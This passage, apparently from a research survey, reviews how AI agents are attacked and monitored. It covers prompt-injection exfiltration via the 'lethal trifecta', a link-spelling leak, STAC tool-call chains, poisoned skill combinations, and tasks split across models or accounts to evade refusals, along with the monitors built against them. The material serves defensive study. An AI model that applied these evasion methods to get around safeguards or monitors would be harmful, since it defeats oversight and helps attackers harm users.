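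Training a small model purely to solve more of these research tasks raised its success rate on held-out test tasks from 48.7% to 59.3%, but it also raised the share of tasks with a leak from 34.0% to 51.8%, partly because the model sent more queries. Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty based on a classifier that scored the leakage from each batch of queries, both alone and by how much it added to earlier batches. The resulting model solved 58.1% of tasks and leaked in 6.5%. It still sent more queries than the original model, but only 16.8% of them named the company, compared with 42.9% before.

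The measured leakage rate depends on which model serves as observer and judge. On a subset of 100 tasks, the privacy-trained model's rate was 7.3% with the model that had filled both roles throughout, and 14.3% with Claude Opus 4.7. A company that tests its agent against one observer may therefore underestimate what another can infer.

### What the questioner already knows

Operators can record everything their agents release, and history-based access rules and taint labels use such records. But the records don't include what the questioner learned elsewhere. The holder of the hospital data could not have known who had bought a voter list for $20. In the Honolulu scenario, the attacker's plan begins with travel notes already in hand, so even a complete record of questions to the other agents lacks the first step.

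An operator can only guess what questioners already know. If it assumes they know very little, its agents will release facts that some questioners can combine with their own knowledge to infer something sensitive. If it assumes they might know anything, it will have to treat almost every exact answer as dangerous, and its agents will refuse a lot of useful work. The theory-of-mind defence requires a separate guess for each questioner, which probably explains some of the harmless requests it blocked.

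Differential privacy removes the need to guess what an observer already knows, because its bound holds regardless. But the bound limits only what including a person's own record can reveal. If a questioner knows that everyone in a department received the same percentage raise, an accurate average reveals each person's raise, even for someone whose record was left out of the calculation. The privacy budget also does not cover exact records that another company releases about the same people.

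The outside information needed to reveal a sensitive fact may also become available only after the disclosure. A record without a name that matches no public list today may match one published next year, and the operator cannot take back the copies it has already given out.

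## Chains of permitted tool calls within one session

One agent usually takes every step in a chain of tool calls, so a single trace contains them all, whereas part of the harmful combination lies outside the system when a questioner combines disclosures in private. Data-flow chains move private information, one permitted step at a time, to someone who should not have it. In state-change chains, each step removes a safeguard that the next one relies on, until an ordinary action does damage.

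### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can therefore steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. GitHub's official MCP server alone provided all three. An agent using it could read public issues, which anyone can file, then read private repositories, and then open a pull request that exposed the private data.

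More often, users assemble the combination from different companies' tools, and no single vendor can fix it. The ClawHub scan by Wang and colleagues found 6,996 pairs of individually acceptable skills that together could read credentials and files and send data over the network. A human reviewer judged 5 of 20 sampled pairs to be a real risk (95% interval 9% to 49%). The scan did not cover exposure to untrusted text, which depends on what reaches the agent rather than on what its tools can do.

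Willison recommends removing one of the three ingredients, usually the agent's ability to send data out, since this reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this with fixed rules that limit outbound network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out.

Several cases collected in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* show how easy it is to overlook ways an agent can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could expose a user's files through its seemingly harmless ability to email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could include images from outside servers, so opening one could send an attacker a download link to the files.

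In July 2026, Ayush Paul found a subtler case in Claude's chat service. To stop the agent from writing private data into a web address, Anthropic had restricted its page-fetching tool to addresses typed by the user, search results, and links on pages already fetched. Paul built a site whose links let the agent spell out personal details one letter at a time. Each choice among 26 links conveyed at most 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), but the sequence of fetches revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The letters came together on the attacker's server, but the agent's trace contained the same sequence, so a check on the whole trace could have detected it.

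Newer models are also harder to trick. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 scenarios with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.5%. If attempts at the same scenario tend to fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 72, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

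### A safeguard removed at each step

No data leaves the system in the lost-document example from Li and colleagues. The harm is in the number of copies that remain.

| Step | Copies left |
|---|---|
| Compress the document into an archive | 2 |
| Delete the original | 1 |
| Delete all archives | 0 |

An agent can lose a document by archiving it, deleting the original, and then deleting the archive during a cleanup. Deleting the original is reasonable because the archive exists, and deleting old archives is reasonable because they are usually duplicates. If the cleanup comes before the other two steps, the document survives in the new archive. A taint label would not prevent the loss, since nobody receives anything improper.

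Li and colleagues built STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), first released in September 2025 and revised in 2026, to generate chains automatically. GPT-4.1 proposes a sequence of two to six tool calls in a simulated setting such as a bank or an office, then runs each call there and repairs any that fail. Another model, Qwen3-32B, writes innocent-looking user messages that would lead to every call except the last.

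In the test, GPT-4.1 plays the user and has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, adapting its message after each reply. A separate GPT-4.1 judge scores progress towards that call from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counts as success.

The researchers load the earlier steps into the agent's conversation as history, so the agent appears to have cooperated already, although it did not carry out those steps. Someone with a hijacked account might be able to do the same, but the results do not show how often an agent would carry out a chain from the first step. The simulated attacker also knows all the tools and stored data, which an outsider usually would not.

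STAC requires only the tool calls before the last to be harmless. If the last call is harmful by itself, the harm does not come from the combination. The benchmark therefore includes both combined harms and harmful requests preceded by harmless calls.

The dataset has 483 cases, 85% of which have only two or three tool calls. Li and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Success on first try | Success within three tries |
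|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |
| Mean | 80.0% | 91.2% |

Magistral refused at most 3.1% of the time and more often failed to complete the task, so its lower rate is not a sign of caution.

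### How much the chain adds

A success rate of 91.2% does not show that chaining is dangerous, because the agents might have made the final call anyway. The contribution of the combination is the difference between two rates:

contribution = success with the whole combination − success with the last request alone.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on the 390 cases from their four larger environments. It succeeded in 95.1% of cases with the chain of tool calls and in 72.8% with the final request alone, so the chain raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points.

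Most successes therefore did not need the chain. The final request failed by itself in 27.2% of all cases, so at most that share needed the chain, and at least 22.3% did. These cases make up between 23% and 29% of the successes, which were 95.1% of all cases, if repeating each run would give the same result. The final request alone also succeeded more often than two other multi-turn attack methods, which succeeded in 53.2% and 61.5% of their cases, although one used a different judge and the other a smaller set of cases.

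Some of the 22.3 points probably came from extra tries, since the full attack had up to three and the single request had one. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1's second and third tries added six points, so the chain itself may have added closer to 16.

The comparison could also understate the chain's contribution. The judge scores progress towards the final call, but in the archive case that call does no harm while the original still exists, so some of the 72.8% may come from agents complying with harmless requests. The difference measures how much a chain helps to obtain the final call, which isn't quite the same as how much it contributes to the damage.

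Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with real file and browser tools connected through MCP. The attacker could read the tools' descriptions but had to discover what files and data existed. Attacks with a chain prepared and tested in advance succeeded in 35.5% of 139 cases. When the attacker improvised on 32 of the same tasks, four attacks succeeded (12.5%, 95% interval 4% to 29%). Improvised attacks succeeded in 21.1% of a larger set of 356 tasks, so the smaller sample may exaggerate the gap between prepared and improvised attacks.

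This comparison does not isolate the effect of the chain either, because the prepared attacks also gave the attacker a tested plan. The 35.5% figure also depends on who judges success, since a second model reviewing the same runs classed 52.9% as complete.

### Telling the agent to look back

The simplest defence against a chain is to tell the agent to consider the whole conversation before it acts. Li and colleagues tried several versions of this on GPT-4.1 by adding text to the agent's instructions.

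| Added instructions | First try | Within two tries | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Summarise the user's intent so far | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| Follow lessons from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits cut the attacker's first-try success rate by nearly 29 percentage points, but most of that protection disappeared when the attacker adapted. The protection from lessons drawn from earlier attacks lasted better, but those lessons had an advantage because the team drew them from 124 attacks in the same four environments that supply 390 of the 483 cases.

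The attacker did worse when it had the exact wording of the defence. Its success rate within three tries against the harm-and-benefit instructions fell from 86.7% to 79.5%. Instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the final request, it began to argue with the instructions, which gave the agent more reason to refuse.

These are single runs with a sampling error of about three points either way. The three reported measures cover only attacks, so they do not show how much legitimate work the added instructions would block. Reported reductions on replayed STAC chains are larger for monitors that follow a whole history, such as MAGE, but a replayed chain cannot adapt to the monitor.

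### A harmful plan from one ordinary request

STAC requires an attacker who stays in the conversation, but *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful plans that follow from a single request to an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among other agents. In the paper's main example, a user wants live customer account data on a cloud dashboard so that board members can view it on their own devices. The orchestrator plans three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them to the dashboard with automatic updates. Each subtask looks routine, but the plan sends personal data to an outside service without the data protection agreement that company policy requires.

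The paper offers a theorem about when such plans escape detection. Let f_c(Tᵢ) be the risk score, from 0 to 1, that classifier c gives to subtask Tᵢ. The fragmentation score of a plan P is

FS(P) = 1 − max f_c(Tᵢ),

where the maximum is over all subtasks and classifiers. If every classifier blocks a subtask that scores τ or more, the theorem states that the plan passes if and only if FS(P) > 1 − τ.

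The plan passes exactly when its highest score is below τ, and subtracting both from 1 gives the condition. This proves the theorem, but the theorem only restates the definition and would also hold for a harmless plan.

The first theorem also does not support the paper's larger claim that no better per-subtask classifier can close the gap. Suppose three subtasks score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The fragmentation score is 0.6, so the plan passes. A better classifier that scores the last subtask 0.7 lowers the fragmentation score to 0.3 and blocks the plan. A second theorem states the larger claim directly, but its proof assumes that a subtask is safe if the existing classifiers score it zero.

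The experiment also counts against the larger claim. When a language model scored each subtask separately against the company's policy, at least one subtask scored 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 14 scenarios. A score of 4 counted as a violation when the same model scored whole plans. Some of these high scores may be false alarms, since the model also gave failing scores to 5 of 14 plans that complied with the policy.

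If every subtask of a forbidden plan also appears, in the same words, in some permitted plan, a check that examines one subtask at a time must either let the forbidden plan through or block a permitted one, because it has to treat identical subtasks the same way. For example, publishing to an outside dashboard may be fine for regional totals but forbidden for customer records. A check avoids this problem if it has information about where the data came from.

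With the open model gpt-oss-20b as orchestrator, 10 of 14 requests (71%, 95% interval 42% to 92%) produced a plan that met the paper's criteria for an attack. Ahad and colleagues mark one of the ten as having harm that is already visible in a single subtask, so the stricter count is nine. The paper used two content-moderation classifiers to determine whether a subtask "passed", and neither flagged any of the 42 subtasks. Another classifier, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42, but also 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless plans.

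The proposed defence is a plan-level verifier, a model that reads the whole plan before any agent starts and must cite any policy clause the plan violates. It caught all 10 attacks and cleared all 8 harmless plans. Because the samples are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 69% to 100% for detection and 0% to 37% for false blocks.

The perfect detection rate is also circular. A scenario counted as an attack only if this same verifier labeled its plan unsafe, so the verifier could not have missed one. The verifier was uncertain about the other four plans, all of which the policy-scoring model had rated as violations. Ahad and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan automatically only when the verifier's confidence is above 0.85. Only four of the ten plans reached that level, and a person would have to review the rest.

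The paper's taint rules, four fixed rules about data flow, provide better evidence because they were not used to define what counted as an attack. One of them, for example, forbids sending retrieved records to an outside destination. The rules flagged 12 of the 14 attack plans (interval 57% to 98%) and none of the 8 harmless ones.

In the dashboard case, a check with access to the policy could refuse the request before any plan is made, because the request already names the customer data and the outside service. Checking the plan is more useful when the orchestrator adds something the user never mentioned, such as an outside destination for an internal inventory.

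Ahad and colleagues also conclude that better planners increase the risk, based on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B producing only 5 confirmed attacks. But that model produced no plan in 5 of the 14 scenarios, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Skills that are harmful only when loaded together

An attacker can also plant a chain in the agent's skills, so that an innocent request sets it off. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a set of skills for reviewing prescriptions. One gives less prominence to recently discontinued drugs, another rates interactions involving those drugs as less severe, and a third drops low-priority alerts from the summary. Each change has a plausible clinical reason, but together they remove a warning about a severe drug interaction before the doctor can read it.

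In this state-change chain, the damaged state is the agent's own context. The harm is an omission, so a check on the final action would find nothing forbidden. A check on the summary would have to compare it with the original patient records to find the omission.

Zhu and colleagues built 213 such cases from real ClawHub skills, averaging 3.25 skills each. They tested them on three agent systems (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), each with eight models. The mean attack success rate over the 24 combinations was 89.4%. Averaged over the three systems, the rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6 (76.5%) and GPT-5.4 (80.6%) and highest for Qwen 3 72B (97.1%). Every case had already succeeded once during construction, so these rates measure how well working attacks carry over to other models, not how often an attacker's first design would work.

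In cases with three altered skills, restoring any one to its original version cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%. If these cases otherwise succeed about as often as the average, the last altered skill adds more than 70 percentage points, compared with 22.3 for STAC's chains. Much of the difference comes from how the cases were selected, since three reviewers admitted a case only if they all agreed that undoing any single change removed the harm. STAC has no such requirement.

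In the control experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, models complied less often when a risky pair of skills was installed. They complied in 11 of 18 trials, compared with 17 with no skills, a drop of 33 percentage points. The two results are compatible because the user in the control asked outright for the harmful act, so the skills could do little to increase compliance. In the prescription case, the user asks for an honest review, and the harm comes only from the skills.

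Scanners that inspect one skill at a time approved altered skills (87% to 94%) almost as often as the originals (91% to 97%). Three scanners that read all of a case's skills together did little better, approving 82% to 83% of the altered sets and 83% to 88% of the original ones.

Zhu and colleagues got better results from a more structured joint scan. A model first summarises what each skill does and under what condition, then works out what the skills would do in sequence, and then describes a situation in which the result would be unsafe. The scan lowered the approval rate by more than 30 points for ordered chains like the prescription case. It helped less when separate fragments came together only in the final output.

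An attacker still has to get several altered skills onto the same agent. Publishing them as one suite would be an obvious way, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Newer models under gradual pressure

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others. A simulated customer tries to get a shop's agent to do something its policy forbids, such as sending a refund to an outside address. The target is a single forbidden action rather than a combination of permitted ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about chains, but they do show whether a gradual approach works better than a direct one.

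| Customer's approach | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set strategy | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Small commitments leading to the goal | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| Story with adaptive pressure | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Same, after an unrelated permitted task | 42% | 51% | 51% |

The percentages in the table are failure rates, which include cases where the agent refused the forbidden action but did not complete the legitimate alternative. The agents therefore took forbidden actions less often than these percentages.

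Small commitments leading towards the goal added zero to four points, well within the uncertainty of a test based on only 17 scenarios, each repeated with different names and order numbers. Splitting the same request over more turns did not raise the average failure rate for GPT-5.6 and Mistral Large 3, which was 39.9% with more turns and 42.2% without.

The unrelated task had a much larger effect. When the agent first completed an ordinary, permitted request from the customer, the failure rate on the later attack rose by 14 to 18 points in these three models. Sending the agent the full policy again just before the attack made almost no difference.

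This makes STAC's 22.3 points harder to interpret. The earlier task in TACT-Bench contributes no part of the harm, yet it makes the agent more likely to fail. STAC's invented history also shows a cooperating agent, and the final-request test removed that history along with the steps of the chain. Some of the chain's apparent contribution may therefore come from having a friendly conversation first, on any topic. A test that put an unrelated history before the same final request would separate the two effects.

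## Forbidden tasks split over separate requests, accounts and models

Someone who splits a forbidden task over separate requests can combine the answers on a machine that no provider can inspect. The final step may just be pasting two pieces of code into one file. A chain of tool calls like those in STAC ends in an action that a check could block, but when a task is split this way, the step that completes the harm need not be a tool call.

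### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early demonstration of splitting a harmful task between models. Capable models usually refuse harmful requests, and the models that comply tend to be weak. But many harmful tasks can be divided into a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. An attacker can give the hard part to the capable model and the easy part to the weak one. The attacker doesn't have to trick the capable model, because it produces only harmless output.

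In one test, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security hole. The test used 100 programming problems with three possible holes each, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and had the hole. Claude 3 Opus alone never produced such a program.

| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
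| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

When the same weak model handled both parts of the split task, the Llama models barely improved and the other two did worse, so the gain came from combining models. That gain varied a lot. The jump from about 3% to 43% that Jones and colleagues highlight is the largest of the five gains, while combining Mixtral with Opus added only six points.

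The weak model's part of the task is harmful by itself and would fail a reasonable check, but the attacker runs that model without any checks. The capable model's provider receives only requests it would allow.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that even a single well-guarded model can leak harmful information by answering questions that have both innocent and harmful uses. Making the model harder to trick does not help with such questions. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* attributes this to missing context, since a user can withhold the facts that would reveal a misuse.

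*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a weaker model directed stronger ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b could not solve any of a set of hard security exercises directly, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it gave narrow tasks to GPT-5.2 agents in separate conversations and combined their results. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks split up within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread over several.

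### How much splitting helps an attacker

Splitting matters only for tasks that the attacker's own model cannot do and that a capable model refuses. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measure misuse uplift:

uplift = success with the strong model's help − success with the weak model alone.

They generated 4,800 multiple-choice questions and kept those that strong models without safeguards agreed on, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly when the attacker asked directly, used the best of four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal), or split the question.

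| Strong model | Direct | Best jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the most with GPT-5, the model that was hardest to question directly. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions, so the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from extra computation. The test probably overstates uplift, because the team selected questions that the weak models, including the attacker's own, had got wrong. Lucky guesses also count as successes, and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out an attack.

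*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests actions instead of answers. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a code repository. The team wrote 101 workflow templates by hand and filled them in from a catalogue of 335 tool operations. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

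The team checked whether each subtask was harmless by itself by showing it to three guard models without the rest of the task. The guards classified 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks as harmless, and human judgments on a sample of 150 agreed with the guards' at least 94% of the time. The remaining 3% or so is about 45 of the roughly 1,500 subtasks. If each belongs to a different task, up to 18% of the tasks contain a subtask that a per-request filter would have stopped.

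The team tested seven agents and cleared the conversation between subtasks to imitate separate accounts. Six (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3) behaved alike, but Qwen3-Coder-30B refused much less from the start.

| Result | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
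| Fully completed, six agents | 0–2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. The agent's own mistakes caused 68% to 97% of failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. More competent agents might therefore complete more of these tasks, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than smaller models from the same families. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. An 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, but this is a weak baseline because a determined attacker could run a much larger open model.

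Every subtask in DecompBench acts on the same company's databases and files, so the company could reconstruct the attack from its own logs even if the model's provider could not.

### Vulnerable code from ordinary work orders

The pieces also stay in one place in *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026). The attacker can write tickets, the work orders that programmers receive. Each of the 199 attacks consists of three routine-looking tickets for one of ten web applications. Together the tickets introduce a security hole. Across all the attacks, the holes cover 31 recognised classes of weakness. A test program then attacks the running application, so the success rate does not depend on a judge's opinion.

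Nine production coding agents, working on each ticket in a fresh session, produced exploitable code in 53% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86% (GPT-5.3) of attacks. They refused twice in more than 5,000 tickets. When the researchers openly asked four of the agents for the same vulnerabilities in a single request, the two Claude models produced vulnerable code at most 1.9% of the time and otherwise mainly refused. The two GPT models produced it 9.3% and 20.4% of the time and otherwise mainly wrote a secure version.

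The agents' lack of memory of earlier tickets explains only part of the gap between staged and direct requests. Steinberg and Gal repeated the test in one continuous session and conclude that memory closes about half the gap, but their figures for the four agents tested both ways imply between 4% and 35%. GPT-5.4 still produced exploitable code in 59.8% of attacks with all three tickets in its context, compared with 61.8% without. A complete record is therefore not enough if the model reading it does not recognise the tickets' combined effect.

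The pieces all end up in the repository, so somebody can review the combined change. Ten models asked to do an ordinary code review of such changes approved an average of 24.8% of those with a confirmed security hole. With access to the whole codebase, they approved 16.4%. Telling five reviewers to think like a hired attacker and name the specific weakness cut approvals to between 3.0% and 17.6%.

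The smallest of these, Gemma-4-E4B, caught 88.4% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real changes from GitHub. If one change in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 52 false alarms for every attack it caught. The improvement from the new instructions may also be smaller against an attacker who expects them, since the researchers chose the attacks partly for getting past ordinary reviews.

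### Cases on record

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had about thirty targets around the world. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the attackers used a program outside Anthropic's systems to give Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign later, and could do so only by connecting evidence from separate sessions in its records.

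*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, is based on prompt logs that attackers had left on their own machines. Some attackers had spread risky work over several sessions and files. The clearest case was Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents. The agents followed 15 written playbooks, and no agent had the full objective. Hephaestus's operators compromised several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

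Splitting was one of several methods in the logs, and the attackers often did not need it. Models frequently accepted an unsupported claim that the user owned the system or had permission to test it. One attacker whose model refused switched to an uncensored one. Talos does not report how often each method appeared, and its collection covers only attackers careless enough to leave logs behind, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how common splitting is. Talos could also see the pieces of a split task together on the attackers' machines, an advantage that providers lack.

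### Judging accumulated requests

A sequential monitor reads the accumulated requests each time a new one arrives and judges whether they add up to a forbidden task. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues introduced a lightweight version in 2025, and Steinberg and Gal put its detection rate at about 93%. The monitor works within a continuous session, so it depends on the requests arriving under one identity.

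*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a monitor's alarm as useful only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one example, the agent completes the harm at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 is too late, while an alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless. The paper's monitors had an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks (guessing gives 0.5), but all 17 monitor configurations were poor at raising the first alarm within this window. A language model simulated both the agent and its tools in these runs, so results on real traffic may differ.

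A provider that can link a customer's sessions can examine requests from earlier ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first judged split questions one at a time with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, which had an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack raised its AUC to 0.76. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had Llama 3 70B judge them together. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.71 on single requests. But false alarms rose considerably when suspicious requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

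For requests spread over several accounts, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups them by meaning:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and assigns it to the nearest group of earlier requests from any account.
3. If the new request is fairly suspicious, or enough suspicion has built up in the group, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse.

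Most requests never reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while blocking something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false blocks.

That is a real improvement, but it comes with many false blocks. A rate of 1.47% means false blocks in about 400 of the test's 27,200 harmless conversations, more than the 272 harmful conversations it included. The ratio of false blocks to attacks would be higher on a service where attacks are rarer. The test also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, but a refusal stops the attacker only if the refused piece is essential and a second attempt fails.

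### When requests cannot be grouped

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable account information. Its system learns to place the pieces of one harmful task close together even when their wording has little in common, and a second component reduces false matches between people who only share a topic. The system detected more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false block rate below 0.2%.

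A later study with the same first author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), reached a much less encouraging result. Sun, Zhao and colleagues added honest users who want the same functionality as the attacker. They built 91 forbidden programming tasks that need 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for those pieces. A request for a piece is harmful only if the answer goes to somebody who is collecting the others, and nothing in the request shows whether it does.

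Suppose a task needs three pieces, and the provider cannot tell the attacker's requests for them apart from 10, 20 and 50 honest requests respectively. Withholding any one piece stops the attack, so the provider should withhold the first, which blocks only 10 honest requests. If the provider instead tosses a coin beforehand to decide whether to withhold that piece from everyone, it blocks five honest requests on average, and the attack succeeds half the time.

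With many tasks and one attempt per piece, the lowest attack success rate the provider can guarantee on every task is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of honest requests blocked and D is the number of honest requests for the rarest piece of each task, added up over all the tasks. In the study's data, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the honest requests. A provider that wants to block no more than 1% of them can afford a B of about 114, which leaves the attacker a success rate of at least 94% on some task.

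This calculation assumes that honest requests also come from unfamiliar sources, so the trade-off depends on the habits of honest users as well as those of attackers. If honest users return under accounts the provider recognises and the attacker uses new ones, the provider can hold back requests from new accounts. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every first attempt and blocked only 0.8% of honest requests.

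Retries weaken this protection. When the provider could block at most 1% of honest requests, the attacker's success rate in the favourable arrangement rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Blocked honest users also retry, and blocking all their attempts uses up the limit faster. If the provider counts people who never get an answer instead of blocked requests, retries alone do not change the trade-off. But the attacker can also learn from refusals what gets through. In a separate experiment, an attacker who did this had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who did not adapt.

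Sun, Zhao and colleagues then tested practical defences, allowing each attacker one attempt. They set the limits at 1% of honest requests for the same functionality and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

| Defence | Attack success | Same-functionality requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping by meaning, as in *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping across accounts, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
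| Judging accumulated requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of who collects the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are not available to a real provider, but they separate the problem of understanding language from that of knowing where the answers go. Better language understanding could bring a defence closer to the second-to-last row, which still blocks more than a fifth of the honest requests. Avoiding those blocks requires knowing where the answers go. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the judge of accumulated requests cut attack success to 2.5%, but it did so by blocking 65% of the honest requests.

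The difference from TwinGate's own results is probably mostly due to these honest users. TwinGate's original test did not pair each piece of an attack with harmless requests for the same functionality, so recognising the subject was more useful there. The later study also used a version of TwinGate that had not been trained on these programming tasks, which may have lowered its score.

A defender could do better on real traffic than in this test. Nobody outside the providers knows how many honest users request the pieces of a given attack. If such requests made up 1% of traffic, blocking 22.3% of them would affect only 0.22% of all requests. A provider might accept that to prevent a grave harm, but it would need a nearly perfect list of the dangerous tasks and the requests that contribute to them. The test also used synthetic programming tasks, and the researchers chose how to group the honest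 users instead of observing real groupings.

### Privacy and sharing between providers

Most ways of finding out who receives the answers reduce privacy or restrict access. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest reliable links between accounts, payment, reputation, rate limits, and credentials that preserve privacy. Requiring proof of identity makes extra accounts harder to obtain but also shuts out people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Rate limits restrict researchers with many legitimate questions as well as attackers.

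To monitor across accounts, a provider has to keep requests and compare them across customers. An attacker can spread a task over months, so a short retention period limits what the monitor can find, while a long one exposes every customer's history to leaks and misuse. When a group of requests looks suspicious, a model or a human reviewer has to read excerpts from several customers' conversations together, and most of those customers may be innocent because attacks are rare.

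If an attacker sends the pieces of a task to different companies, no single company receives all of them. Companies already share some findings after attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) used the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to classify a year of attacks that Anthropic had investigated, and some of the results went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. This helps other companies recognise methods, but it does not let them connect the pieces of an attack in progress. To do that, competitors would have to exchange requests, or some fingerprint of them, while customers were still using the services. Even then, the exchange would not cover a model running on the attacker's own computer, where the harmful step takes place in the method that Jones and colleagues studied.

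### Pieces that are available elsewhere

Blocking one piece of a harmful task achieves little if the attacker can find that piece with a search engine. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mention a man who detonated a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about state fireworks law, among other things. Refusing to answer that question would have inconvenienced many people and probably hindered him very little. The team also found that web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests.

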